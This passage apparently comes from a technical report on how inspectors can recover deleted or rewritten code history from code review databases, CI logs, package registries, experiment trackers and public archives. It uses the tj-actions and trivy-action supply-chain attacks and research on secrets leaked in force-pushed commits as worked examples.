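| GitHub | GitHub doesn't number versions | If GitHub squashed the commits during the merge, all the drafts on the branch at that time, through the pull request ref. Versions that a force push replaced, only by hash and only while GitHub stores them. |
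| GitLab | At each push to the merge request's branch | Every pushed version, unless someone has deleted the merge request or GitLab has removed older data |
| Gerrit | At each upload of an amended commit | Every uploaded patch set |

None of the three can show versions that the developer squashed before pushing them.

### The review database

GitHub and GitLab store comments, approvals, check results and the times of each action in databases, separately from the commits under review. A force push doesn't change these records. Even if every replaced commit is gone from Git storage, the review record may still show who looked at a change and what they thought of it.

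GitLab's database also contains part of the code. According to GitLab's *Merge request diffs development guide*, the server creates entries for each version of a merge request. They include the hashes at either end of the version, and the hash, message, author, committer and dates of every commit in it. GitLab also stores the text of the diff for each changed file (the added and removed lines with a little surrounding code), mainly so that the review page loads quickly.

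GitLab saves a patch ID for each version, which is a hash of the changes but not of the parent commits, author or message. If a developer squashes a branch without altering the result, the squashed commit should have the same patch ID as the last version before the squash, so an inspector can match the two even though their commit hashes differ. GitLab also saves a count of the commits in each version and doesn't update it if someone deletes the entries for individual commits. If a version has a count of six but only four entries, two are missing, though a database fault could have caused this as well as deliberate deletion.

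The author and committer names in the database are no more reliable as evidence than those in Git itself, because they come from the commits and GitLab doesn't link these entries to user accounts. The entries also aren't chained together by hashes as Git commits are, so an administrator could edit one without invalidating the rest. In principle, an inspector could test a stored diff by applying it to the older files and recomputing the commit hash from the result and the saved details. That would work only if the diff is complete and the inspector can also recover details such as the time zone and any signature.

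Diffs are often incomplete. GitLab's *Merge request diffs storage* describes them as size-limited copies, so a very large change may be cut short. Some installations store diffs outside the database, and others move them out once a newer version exists or seven days after the merge. An inspector who receives only a copy of the database may find the diff fields empty and will need the files in outside storage too. Debian's *merge_request_diff.rb*, a copy of one of GitLab's source files, includes a state for versions without file changes. An inspector may therefore find a version's hashes and messages but none of its code.

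Gerrit is an exception to this division. Since version 3, it has stored review discussions in the Git repository itself, as Linaro's *Accessing Gerrit Metadata Through Git* explains. An inspector with a copy that includes the right refs can read the comments offline. The drawback is that whoever controls the repository's storage controls both the code and the discussion.

### Five draft commits and one merged commit

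Suppose a developer at a lab that uses GitLab opens a merge request for a new optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts a model after each step. The developer fixes an unrelated crash along the way, decides that the optimiser isn't worth keeping, and removes it. The branch ends up with five commits in three pushes:

| Version | Pushed | Commits in the version | Difference from main |
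|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | 1a4e "Add optimiser settings", 2bd7 "Add optimiser" | The optimiser and its settings |
| 2 | Tuesday | The two above, 3c90 "Fix data loader crash", 47fa "Tune optimiser" | The tuned optimiser, its settings and the crash fix |
| 3 | Wednesday | The four above, 5e12 "Remove optimiser" | The crash fix only |

On Thursday GitLab squashes the branch into one commit, 8d33, and merges it. Anyone who reads main now sees a small crash fix and no sign of an optimiser. If nobody has deleted anything, the review record still shows:

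- the hashes, messages, authors and dates of all five draft commits
- the optimiser's code as it stood on Monday and on Tuesday, in the stored diffs
- a note for each push that added commits, with the time
- the reviewers' comments and the lines of code they refer to
- who approved the merge request, who merged it and when
- whether the automatic checks passed for the versions that CI tested

The database has no separate diff for the code after 3c90, because the developer pushed that commit together with 47fa. But a ref for 5e12 leads back through all four earlier drafts, so the inspector can read the code after each commit as long as GitLab keeps that ref. The patch ID of version 3 should match that of 8d33, which would connect the crash fix on main to this merge request even if the commit message doesn't mention the request.

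If the developer had instead squashed the branch on their own machine and force-pushed it on Thursday morning, GitLab would have added a fourth version with one commit and kept the other three. The difference would matter more on GitHub, where the pull request ref would lead to all five drafts after a squash during the merge, but only to the new commit after a local squash and force push. In the second case, the inspector would need the hash 5e12 from the pull request page or a push record.

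### What the code host may no longer have

Changes pushed straight to a branch skip review, so they have no comments, approvals or saved versions. Gerrit lets users with permission push this way, and GitHub and GitLab do too unless the lab blocks it. A researcher working alone on an experimental branch may never open a pull request, so the review record probably covers exploratory work less well than production code.

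Project owners and administrators can also delete a GitLab merge request along with its review record, and individual comments are easier to remove. GitLab numbers a project's merge requests in sequence, so a missing number suggests a deletion. An inspector with sufficient access can use GitLab's *Merge requests API* to list the remaining merge requests in every state, including closed and merged, and look for gaps.

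If a commit isn't reachable from any ref, GitLab normally deletes it after a two-week grace period, or after 30 minutes if an administrator starts the clean-up by hand. A replaced commit is most likely to be deleted if it never had a merge request, comment or pipeline and the repository has no forks.

Removing a commit on purpose takes more work. On GitHub, a single ref in any branch, tag, pull request or fork keeps it, and users can't delete pull request refs or cached pages themselves. On a self-hosted server, they have to ask the site administrator, who may work for the lab. On the cloud service, they have to ask GitHub's support staff, so an outside company will know about the removal. Under GitHub's instructions for self-hosted servers, a request should include the repository's name, the number of affected pull requests and the hash of the first commit that the rewrite changed. An inspector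 can find that hash in old requests if the administrator keeps them.

After such a removal, closed pull requests that led to the removed commits can no longer display their changes, even if the pull requests had nothing to do with the removed file. The usual filtering tool also strips signatures from commits, including many older than the removed data. If a lab requires signed commits and the inspector finds years of unsigned ones, someone has probably filtered the repository.

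An inspector also needs a hash to open an unreachable commit on GitHub's website. GitHub accepts a partial hash of as few as four characters if only one commit matches. GitGuardian estimates that an attacker could try all 65,536 four-character combinations in about half a day per repository. Guessing works much less well in a large repository. One with a million commits has about 15 commits for every combination, so a searcher would need longer prefixes and far more attempts. An inspector with legal authority can instead ask whoever runs the server to list the unreachable commits in its storage.

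### Reasons to delete a commit completely

Labs sometimes have good reason to remove a commit from every system, most commonly because it contains a password or API key. Even then, deletion is rarely the best remedy. GitHub advises users to revoke the leaked key first, and notes that this may make a rewrite unnecessary. Leon argues that replacing the key is the only safe response, because copies of the commit may survive anywhere in the fork network.

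Personal data is harder to handle, because nobody can revoke a home address or a medical record. If an employee commits a file of users' phone numbers by mistake, privacy law may require the lab to erase it, and the file isn't fully erased while any pull request ref or cached page preserves it. Companies also delete code for security reasons. GitLab's *Purge Git data*, written for the company's own staff, gives the example of a security fix that someone posts on the public site too early, which could reveal the flaw to attackers before customers have the fix.

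An agreement that forbade labs to delete anything would therefore conflict with their other duties. An agreement could instead require labs to record each deletion, with the commit hashes, the date, the reason and the person who approved it. The hashes wouldn't expose the phone numbers, and an inspector who later found a deleted commit's hash in a build log would know why the lab couldn't produce the commit. The inspector would still have to trust the lab's account of what the commit contained, unless someone independent had looked at it before the deletion.

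## Build logs, package registries and experiment trackers

CI services, package registries and experiment trackers (which log model training) keep records outside Git storage, so a force push doesn't change them. Most of these records contain a commit hash and little or no code.

### One push through CI

Suppose a developer pushed d05e, the documentation fix, to main on 11 March 2026, the day before mchen's force push. The lab uses GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, and the repository contains a workflow file that lists the steps to run after each push.

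GitHub creates a run record with the event that triggered the run, the branch, the commit hash, the account and the time. A runner, the machine that does the work, then picks up the job. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* explains that one program on the runner connects to GitHub and waits for jobs. For each job, it starts a second program, which runs the workflow's steps as shell scripts in a temporary folder. The runner sends logs, statuses and artifacts to GitHub while the job runs, according to Datadog Security Labs.

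The log starts with details of the runner, which can help an inspector find more copies. GitHub discards its own runners after each job, but a lab that supplies its own may reuse them, and the downloaded code can stay on the disk until a later job overwrites it. By default the checkout step downloads only one commit, so the disk would contain the project's files as of d05e but not the earlier commits.

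The checkout step also prints the hash of the commit it downloaded, which for this push is d05e. For a pull request, GitHub normally tests a temporary merge of the proposed change into the target branch, so the hash in the log may not match any commit in the lab's repository even if nobody has rewritten history. The temporary commit's message lists the two commits that GitHub merged, and the inspector should look for those instead.

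After the checkout, the log contains whatever the build and tests print, which can include some code. When a Python test fails, for example, the error message quotes the failing line and the lines that led to it. Test names can also hint at what the researchers were working on.

| Trace of the push | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Run record and commit status | The commit hash, the time and the result |
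| Checkout lines in the log | The commit hash |
| Other console output | Whatever the programs printed, sometimes a few lines of code |
| Test report | The names of the tests and their results |
| Coverage report (which lines the tests ran) | Often the full source of the tested files |
| Uploaded Python package | The source files in the package |
| Uploaded compiled program | The code in a translated form |
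| Folder on a reused runner | All files as of that commit, until a job overwrites them |

### How long CI records last

GitHub deletes logs and artifacts after 90 days by default. Customers can change this period to 1 to 400 days for private repositories and 1 to 90 days for public ones, according to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*. The range on a self-hosted GitHub server is also 1 to 400 days. A workflow can set a separate period for a single artifact (GitHub, 2020), so an artifact may be deleted long before the log of the build that made it.

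GitHub used to keep run records much longer than logs. It kept them, along with checks and statuses (the pass or fail marks on a commit), for more than 400 days whatever the customer's settings. GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) announced that from 1 October 2026 all of these would follow the same setting as logs, including checks and statuses that other companies' services attach to commits on GitHub.

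With default settings, the log for d05e would have expired around 9 June 2026, so an inspector who arrived on 1 June would have had about a week to copy it. The run record would have survived until at least April 2027 under the old rule, and a later inspector could still have found the hash there, but under the new rule it became due for deletion on 1 October. According to GitHub's documentation, a customised period applies only to new records, so older ones may not be affected. But in the announcement, GitHub tells customers to export anything they want to keep beyond their configured period, because it will be removed automatically.

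GitLab, which many large companies run on their own servers, has by default deleted artifacts after 30 days but kept job logs until someone removes them. A GitLab server may therefore have build logs from years ago, but an inspector has to check the lab's version and settings.

An agreement could require labs to set the longest retention period available for logs. On GitHub that is 400 days, so keeping logs longer would mean exporting them. Users with write access to a repository can also delete its runs, along with their logs, before the logs expire. GitHub's audit log normally records such deletions, but on the cloud service those entries also expire.

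### The tj-actions compromise

An attack on a popular GitHub action in March 2025 showed how much a build log can add to a repository's own records. Actions are ready-made steps that people publish as repositories for others to use in their workflows. A workflow identifies an action by its name and a ref, usually a version tag such as v45. The runner downloads whatever commit the ref points to when the job starts and prints that commit's hash in the log.

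The GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a change affects. Over 23,000 repositories used it when it was attacked, according to Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*. The attacker added a malicious commit, 0e58ed8, and moved the action's existing tags to it. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, put the number of affected tags at 361. The malicious code printed passwords and access tokens into the build logs of projects that used the action, and anyone could read the logs of public projects. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, noticed the attack when the action connected to an unexpected internet address.

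The users' own repositories gave no sign of this, because a workflow file that named v45 looked the same before, during and after the attack, even though v45 pointed to different commits. The logs, however, recorded the commit each run used. Kodem Security's *Vulnerability Alert* collected reports of a run at about 17:47 UTC on 14 March that used the expected commit and a later run, at about 20:05, that downloaded the malicious one. If both runs used the same tag, the attacker moved it between those times.

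Esler dates the compromise to 16:57:45 UTC, 50 minutes before the harmless run at 17:47. This may be the time recorded in the malicious commit, and an attacker can create a commit well before pointing any tags at it. Someone who relied on that time alone could have wrongly concluded that the run was affected.

The workflow files alone also didn't show which repositories had been harmed. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Only 614 of them ran the affected workflow during the period in question, and 218 leaked secrets into their logs. Some of the others had named the action by commit hash instead of by tag, so the attacker couldn't change what they downloaded. Others had run it before the attacker moved the tags.

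The maintainers moved the tags back to safe commits, so anyone who looks up v45 now will find a harmless one. In their release notes, of which SourceForge has a copy, they told people who used tags that no change was needed. To find out what a particular project ran that evening, an investigator needs the project's log, which expired in June 2025 under GitHub's default settings.

The author field would also have misled an investigator. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attacker had disguised the malicious commit as the work of renovate[bot], an automated account that updates dependencies. The commit then went into a pull request from the real bot, and the project merged that request automatically.

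In a similar attack a year later, on 19 March 2026, an attacker force-pushed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the Trivy security scanner. Mondoo's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* reports that the attack on that action lasted about 12 hours. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* advises people who used a version tag to check their run logs for 19 and 20 March. A team that first heard of the problem in July would no longer have had those logs unless it had extended the default retention period.

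Inside a lab, the same method can connect one repository to another. Suppose the training code is in one repository, and the evaluation team's CI downloads it by branch name before each test. The evaluation team's logs could then contain the hash d05e even if someone deleted every run in the training repository. An inspector looking for a repository's old hashes should therefore search the logs of every project that depends on it.

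### From an artifact back to its source

An artifact can outlast its build log, but an inspector has to work out which commit produced the artifact. Registries usually identify an artifact by a content digest, a hash of the file's bytes, so an inspector can check that the package on a lab's server is the one a customer downloaded. But the digest has no built-in link to a commit hash, because the build turns the source into different bytes.

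A container image packages a program with the software it needs to run. The registry stores the image's layers of files and a manifest that lists their digests, and the manifest's own digest identifies the whole image. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as trainer:1.4, but in many registries a tag can be moved to a different image, as Git tags were in the tj-actions attack. An inspector should record the digest as well as the tag, because the same tag may later point to a different image.

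Builders often write the source commit into the image as a label, usually named org.opencontainers.image.revision. Its value is text that the build process supplies. Many builds also put a version string in the program. For example, Git can generate v1.4-3-gd05e for a commit that is three steps after the tag v1.4 and has a hash beginning with d05e (the g stands for Git). It can add "-dirty" if there were uncommitted changes. The Go compiler normally embeds the full commit hash and a flag for uncommitted changes when it builds from a Git repository.

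These strings are distributed with the program, so a customer's server or an old crash report may contain d05e long after the lab's own logs have expired. But the registry doesn't check a label against the source, and a build script can write the wrong hash by accident, for instance by reusing a value from an earlier build. The inspector can ask about the hash in a label, but the label's accuracy depends on whoever ran the build.

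### What a provenance attestation contains

A provenance attestation records the same link in a standard form and is usually signed. The most common format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software against tampering during development and building. The table shows the fields that matter most to an inspector, with invented values for a package built from d05e. A real attestation would contain the full hashes and identify the repository and builder by web address.

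| Field | Invented value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| subject | trainer-1.4.whl, SHA-256 digest 6f0c | The finished artifact |
| externalParameters: repository | The lab's "trainer" repository | Where the build was told to find the source |
| externalParameters: ref | refs/heads/main | The branch |
| resolvedDependencies: gitCommit | d05e | The commit that the branch led to at that moment |
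| builder: id | The lab's CI service | The system responsible for the build |
| metadata: invocationId | run-3318 | This particular build |
| metadata: startedOn | 2026-03-11T09:02:11Z | The start time |
| byproducts | Digest of the build log | Other files that may help an investigation |

The statement's ref field names the branch, main, and its gitCommit field records the commit that main pointed to on the morning of the build. After mchen's force push, main points to 9b37, so an inspector who relied on the branch name alone would find the wrong version. The build identifier can help the inspector find the log, and if the statement contains the log's digest, the inspector can check that nobody has edited the copy the lab provides.

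Under SLSA's model, the accuracy of the statement depends on the builder, which includes the build system's hardware, software and operators. The specification tells users to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, and notes that GitHub's own runners might share one identity while each self-hosted runner might need its own, because not everyone trusts every runner. If the lab runs the builder and controls the signing key, the signature shows only that the lab's system made the statement. A statement from an outside CI vendor is stronger evidence, and some projects also record their attestations in a public transparency log.

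Provenance statements can be incomplete even when everyone involved is honest. SLSA defines levels of increasing strictness, but even Build Level 3 requires only a best effort to list dependencies. A build script might download a second internal repository that the statement doesn't list. A repository's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the build didn't use it.

An inspector can test some of the fields separately. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* notes that the evidence comes from several systems, with files and their digests in the artifact store and information about the builder and the source in the CI system. If the lab has lost the CI log but an outside registry still has the package, the inspector can still confirm that the package matches the digest in the statement. Version 1.2 of the specification also added a Source Track for protecting source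 code, and its second level focuses on history and provenance. A lab that adopted it would have statements about the repository itself as well as the things built from it.

In principle, an inspector could test a label or an attestation by checking out d05e, rebuilding it and comparing the digests. A match would be very strong evidence that the stated source is correct. But many builds can produce different files from the same source, because they include the current time or a folder name or download a newer version of some library, so a mismatch doesn't show that the lab gave a false source. The inspector can unpack both files and compare their contents, which for a Python package may quickly show that only a date differs.

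### Deletion rules at package registries

Labs publish some tools openly and keep most packages in private registries. The rules for deletion vary a great deal between them.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript, lets an owner remove a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner. Nobody can ever reuse a version number, even after the owner removes that version. If the lab's own records say that version 1.1.0 came from b72c, no one can later publish a different 1.1.0 under the same name.

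PyPI, the main registry for Python, gives owners more freedom to delete packages. In *PEP 763*, Woodruff and Challande (2024) described deletion there as completely unrestricted and proposed a 72-hour limit, with an exception for pre-release versions. They withdrew it in September 2025 because the discussion showed that PyPI's usage policies weren't necessarily a matter for Python's formal proposal process. Their survey of 13 registries found that nine restrict deletion by users in some way, so PyPI is in the minority. PyPI also offers yanking, which leaves a release in place but marks it for installers to avoid.

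In June 2023 the maintainer of python-sonarqube-api deleted every release before 2.0.2 from PyPI, then deleted conversations in the source repository and force-pushed over its tags. This made it much harder for users to compare the old releases. Woodruff and Challande, who give this example, note that such deletions make it difficult for outsiders to tell a well-meaning maintainer from someone hiding evidence.

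The files of a package deleted from PyPI may still exist. PyPI publishes a dataset with metadata for every package ever uploaded and keeps the entries when an owner deletes a release. Marshall (2026) used this dataset to reconstruct the download addresses of packages that no longer appear on the site. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, also reports that PyPI leaves the distribution files in place after a removal. An inspector who knows the name of a deleted public package should therefore try to reconstruct its download address before concluding that the package is lost. PyPI could change this practice, so it is safer to copy the files early.

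Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Owners could previously add files to a release of any age. Discussion of a limit restarted after attackers compromised two popular packages through the Trivy action. The change makes it less likely that a file in an old release was added late, although PyPI warns users not to rely on this behaviour yet.

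In a private registry, the lab decides what gets deleted. Amazon's container registry, for instance, lets customers delete images by hand or set rules that delete them automatically once they reach a certain age or number. Labs have a good reason to use such rules, since CI can produce hundreds of large images a week. velodex's *Yank and delete packages* describes a private Python registry where deleting an uploaded file removes its record completely by default, but an administrator can make an index permanent, so that the server refuses to delete anything from it.

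| Registry | When an owner can delete a version | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Within 72 hours if no package depends on it, later only under stricter conditions | The version number, which nobody can reuse |
| PyPI | At any time, as of the latest rules described above | Public metadata and often the files |
| Private container registry | Whenever the lab's settings allow | Copies on machines that downloaded the image |

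A private registry's clean-up rules may have deleted an image from last spring, so its absence is normal. An inspector should ask for the rules first, then look for missing images that the rules would have kept.

### Experiment trackers

Much AI research never goes through CI or a registry. A researcher can edit a training script, run it on a few GPUs and look at the result without committing anything. Scher's evidence on small clusters suggests that such experiments can matter. The best record of them is often in an experiment tracker, a service that collects settings and results from training scripts so that researchers can compare hundreds of attempts.

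Weights & Biases, one of the best-known experiment trackers, records each execution of a script as a run with its own page. According to its *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*, the service automatically collects the link to the remote repository and the hash of the latest commit if the script runs inside a Git folder. The run's page also shows the command that started it, but the company hides the commit and the command from outsiders even in public projects. An inspector therefore needs an account within the lab's organisation or an export from it.

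Researchers often change files without committing them, so the latest commit may not match the code that ran. The company's software can use a patch of those changes, although the help page doesn't mention one. A packaging patch on the code host Tangled quotes the code that restores an old run, which fetches the repository, looks for the recorded commit and then applies a saved patch. The saved patch may preserve code that never entered Git. Whether a particular run has one probably depends on the lab's settings, so an inspector should check the run's stored files.

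The legacy documentation of Neptune, a competing tracker, is more explicit, listing the commit's hash, author, date and message, the current branch, the remotes, a flag for uncommitted changes, and a diff.patch file containing those changes. Both companies have changed owners since 2025, which may affect where old runs are now stored.

Suppose a researcher had d05e checked out on the evening of 11 March and tried a new optimiser by editing the training script. The next day, mchen's force push replaced d05e. The tracker would still have the following, assuming that the software saved a patch:

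| Part of the run | Invented content | Use to an inspector without d05e |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | d05e | Names the missing commit |
| Command | train.py with the option for the new optimiser | Shows which program ran and how |
| Configuration | Learning rate, optimiser, dataset and model size | Describes the experiment |
| Metrics | Training loss at each step | Shows whether the idea worked |
| Patch | 60 changed lines in train.py | Shows the new code, with little of the surrounding file |

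The patch contains only the changed lines and a few neighbouring ones, so the inspector needs d05e to rebuild the whole script. The rewrite altered only a commit message, so the patch would also apply to 9b37. If it failed to apply, the inspector would know that the relevant files had changed between the two versions. The restore code warns that binary files cause problems. A patch made with `git diff` also leaves out new files that nobody has added to Git, so if a researcher wrote the optimiser in a new file and didn't add it, the run's record might include the metrics but not the optimiser's code.

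The configuration and metrics can be more useful than the code for deciding whether an experiment was restricted research. If an agreement forbade work on more efficient training methods, 40 runs comparing optimisers on the same dataset would be hard to explain as routine maintenance. How much the configuration shows depends on what the researcher logged. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, part of a Harvard handbook, advises logging every value that affects the result, including the optimiser and dataset. It also says that an exact repeat requires the code version, software environment, random seeds and data, so an inspector with only the tracker can rarely reproduce a run.

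The commit hash in a tracker is whatever the training machine reported. Verta's *Git* describes a smaller tracker whose software fills in the hash automatically but lets the user type one in. Automatic capture can also fail. In *Wandb not logging git commit/hash*, the Weights & Biases forum user taochen found that runs from one software environment lacked the hash and never learned why. A few runs without hashes are unremarkable, and the inspector can use their times and configurations to look for neighbouring runs that have one.

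A lab may also host its tracker itself. Weights & Biases lets customers install its server in their own cloud account or on their premises, in which case the run data may never reach the vendor's systems. If a training machine had no internet connection, the run may exist only as files on its disk until someone uploads them. An inspector who finds no runs for a busy research team should ask which tracker the team uses and where its data is stored.

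## Public archives, mirrors and backups

Archives and backups store periodic copies of a repository but don't record what anyone did to it. An inspector can compare copies from two dates to find commits that disappeared in between, even if no log of the rewrite exists.

### Comparing two snapshots

A snapshot is the set of commits in a repository at one moment. The inspector takes an earlier snapshot, S1, and a later one, S2, and lists every commit that is in S1 but not in S2. Suppose the lab copied the four-commit repository on the evening of 11 March 2026, the day before mchen's force push, and again on the evening of 13 March:

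| Snapshot | Commits |
|---|---|
| S1, 11 March | a1f3, b72c, c48d, d05e |
| S2, 13 March | a1f3, e905, f61a, 9b37 |
| In S1 but not in S2 | b72c, c48d, d05e |

The inspector now knows that someone rewrote the history within those two days, and therefore which part of the push log to read. The best place to start is b72c, the oldest missing commit. Rapaport and colleagues call such a commit the "root cause" of an alteration, because every commit after it gets a new hash even if its contents stay the same. The developer may also have changed c48d and d05e, which the inspector can check by comparing their trees with those of f61a and 9b37.

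It is best to compare whole repositories before single branches. When a team merges a branch and deletes it, the branch's commits are usually still on main, but a branch-by-branch comparison reports them as missing.

Even if S1 contains no code, only a list of branches and the hashes they pointed to, the inspector can still check whether d05e is an ancestor of the current tip of main. If it is, d05e and everything before it are unchanged. If it isn't, the inspector has found a rewrite but needs another source for the missing commits.

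### Commits that come and go between snapshots

Neither snapshot will include a commit that a developer pushed and replaced between them. Suppose a program takes a snapshot every T hours, and a commit stays on a branch for L hours. If the commit arrives at a random time, the chance that a snapshot includes it is

P = min(1, L/T)

If an archive takes a snapshot every T hours, the next one is equally likely to come at any moment in the T hours after a push. It includes a commit that is removed after L hours only if it comes within those L hours. A commit that lasts six hours therefore has a 25% chance of appearing in a daily snapshot.

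| Time on the branch | Hourly snapshots | Daily | Weekly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 25% | 3.6% | 0.07% |
| 3 days | 100% | 100% | 43% | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.2% |

Backups and pushes don't happen at random times, so an inspector should ask when a backup runs as well as how often. A backup that runs at 2:00 every night will never include a commit that a developer pushes at 9:00 and replaces at 15:00, but it will always include one that stays on the branch overnight.

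Daily snapshots are more likely to capture at least one replaced commit from a longer project. If a researcher pushes ten commits at unrelated times and replaces each after six hours, the chance that at least one appears in a snapshot is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. But if the researcher pushes all ten together and squashes them six hours later, a snapshot will include all of them or none, so the chance is 25%, the same as for a single commit.

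### Copies of branches and copies of stored objects

The formula applies to snapshots made by cloning. A copy of the server's disks also includes unreachable commits, so if the server keeps those for another G hours after the rewrite, the chance becomes

P = min(1, (L + G)/T)

GitLab normally keeps unreachable commits for two weeks before deleting them. If a commit is on a branch for six hours before a rewrite removes it, a monthly backup of the branches has about a 0.8% chance of including it, while a monthly backup of the disks has about a 48% chance. Daily or weekly disk backups are certain to include it.

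A repository can take up much more space on its host than in a clone. The Nixpkgs core team (2025), which maintains a large public collection of software packages, reported that its repository took up 83 GiB on GitHub, while a clone without working files was only 2.5 GiB. The team attributed most of the difference to GitHub's shared storage, which includes every fork, pull request and test merge, although it didn't yet know exactly how GitHub counted the objects.

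A disk copy takes more work to read because the inspector has to list the unreachable commits and separate the interesting ones from thousands of test merges. The stored objects also don't show which branch a commit was on or when it was dropped, so the inspector still needs a push record.

### Software Heritage

Software Heritage, the largest public collection of repository snapshots, preserves source code from more than 370 million projects on GitHub, GitLab and other code hosts. Its crawlers periodically revisit each repository and copy its full state. The archive stores each object once under its hash, and each snapshot points to the commits in the repository at that visit. If a crawler had visited mchen's repository on 11 March and again on 13 March, both snapshots would include a1f3, and b72c would remain available through the first one.

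Software Heritage's visits to a repository are far apart. It reported that its archive was between one and two years behind as of early 2025, though it planned to cut the delay to days or weeks. If a year passes between visits, a commit that lasted six hours has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being archived. Even weekly visits would capture only about one in 28 such commits.

Some code is missing from Software Heritage for other reasons. Very large repositories, such as those of Linux and the Chromium browser, fail to load more often than small ones. The archive also never had a copy of projects that were deleted before it began to cover their code host. An inspector can therefore conclude very little from not finding a commit there.

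### What Rapaport and colleagues found in the archive

Rapaport and colleagues used these snapshots to measure how often developers rewrite public history. They started with more than 310 million repositories and packages in an August 2024 version of the archive. They excluded 199 million that the crawlers had visited only once, since there was nothing to compare, and a small number that didn't use Git. For every branch in the remaining 111 million repositories, they compared successive snapshots and listed the commits that had gone missing.

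The study found missing commits in 1,218,547 repositories, or 1.10%. The rate depended strongly on popularity. Only 0.3% of GitHub repositories with at most one star (a user's bookmark) had an altered history, compared with 3.4% of those with 100 to 999 stars. Popular projects probably have more contributors and more branches to rewrite, and the archive may also visit them more often.

Pull request branches had the largest share of alterations, at 37.57%, followed by main branches at 11.39%. Another 9.56% were on branches belonging to Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies and rewrites its own proposals as new versions come out. In repositories with at least 100 stars, 56% of alterations were on pull request branches and only 1.8% on main branches, which suggests that projects with many users are more careful with main.

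The researchers then sorted the root cause commits by what had changed:

| What changed | Root cause commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Files or folders | 6,693,247 | 76.8% |
| Only metadata, such as the message or a date | 1,160,725 | 13.3% |
| Nothing, but the commit is now only on another branch | 866,113 | 9.9% |

The rewrite of b72c would belong in the metadata row. The first row includes much more than deleted work, because it covers commits whose files the developer edited, removed or spread over several new commits. At least one file disappeared in 1,287,304 cases, about 15% of the total, but "disappeared" means only that the researchers didn't find its path in the next ten generations of commits. So in most rewrites the files were still there in some form.

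The paper's totals are inconsistent. The abstract gives 8.7 million rewritten histories, which matches the 8,720,085 root cause commits in the table, but the introduction and results give 12.5 billion alterations. The paper defines an alteration as a pair of successive snapshots in which at least one commit from the first is missing from the second. By that definition, 12.5 billion would mean more than 10,000 such pairs per affected repository, which seems too many for an archive that visits rarely, even if the researchers counted each branch separately. The larger figure may instead count every missing commit on every branch, including descendants that only got new hashes. That would be about 1,400 per root cause, which is plausible if some rewrites affected long histories. It is also unclear which total the branch percentages refer to. If they refer to the larger one and it counts missing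 commits, a single rewrite near the start of a long history could count for more than a thousand small ones. The number of affected repositories doesn't have this problem and is the safest figure to use.

That number is still a minimum, because the researchers couldn't see a commit that was added and removed between two visits, and they counted several rewrites between the same two visits as one. They also mention an earlier study that took continuous snapshots of the Linux kernel and its contributors' repositories and concluded that the real development history can be lost permanently.

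Some of the missing commits contained passwords or keys. Judging by file names, the researchers found that secrets had been removed from about 75,000 repositories, but the archive still had the files.

### GitHub's public feed and GH Archive

GitHub publishes a feed of events in public repositories, including pushes, comments and new forks, and anyone can read it without an account. GH Archive, a project that the developer Ilya Grigorik started, saves this feed in hourly files. By mid-2025 the archive contained 26 terabytes of events going back to 2015, according to Leon's *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*.

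GH Archive and Software Heritage make up for each other's weaknesses. GH Archive saves an event for each push, so it can contain the hash of a commit that was at the tip of a branch for only ten minutes. But it doesn't save the files, which an investigator has to get from GitHub or another copy. Software Heritage saves the files but visits repositories rarely. An investigator who finds a hash in GH Archive can look it up in Software Heritage if GitHub no longer has the commit.

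### Brizinov's scan for dropped commits

*How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets* (2025) describes how the security researcher Sharon Brizinov used GH Archive to find commits that developers had tried to delete. A developer who pushes a password by mistake often moves the branch back to the previous commit and force-pushes. This push adds no commits, so at the time its entry in the feed had an empty commit list. Brizinov searched for these entries, which also contained the hashes of the dropped tip ("before") and the new one ("head").

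Suppose mchen had simply removed the documentation fix from a public repository by moving main back from d05e to c48d. The event would have had d05e as "before", c48d as "head" and an empty commit list. Brizinov searched for such events since 2020 and fetched each "before" commit from GitHub, which doesn't normally delete unreachable commits. He then scanned the commits with TruffleHog, which recognises passwords and keys and tests whether they still work.

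Brizinov reports thousands of active secrets, though Leon, describing the same research, reports hundreds. Companies paid Brizinov about $25,000 in rewards for reporting leaks. The most serious leak was an access token with administrator rights over every repository of Istio, a widely used tool for managing network traffic between programs. Anyone with the token could have changed the code or published a new release. Istio's team cancelled it soon after he reported it. In another test, he opened a commit that a developer had dropped from a public repository ten years earlier.

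Leon then estimated how many dropped commits such events lead to. GH Archive contained about 15 million pushes with no commits. In a sample of 1,500 repositories, these pushes led to an average of 3.68 distinct unreachable commits each, which he found by following parents back from the "before" commit until he reached one still on a branch. Multiplying the two figures gives about 55 million commits. The estimate is rough because some pushes led to only one commit and others to hundreds, so a few large cases can raise the average.

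The "before" commit was sometimes still on another branch, so nothing had been lost. Sometimes GitHub no longer had it. Leon's scanner then prints a message that someone probably removed the commit manually. But Leon says routine garbage collection is another possible reason, so the message doesn't prove deliberate deletion.

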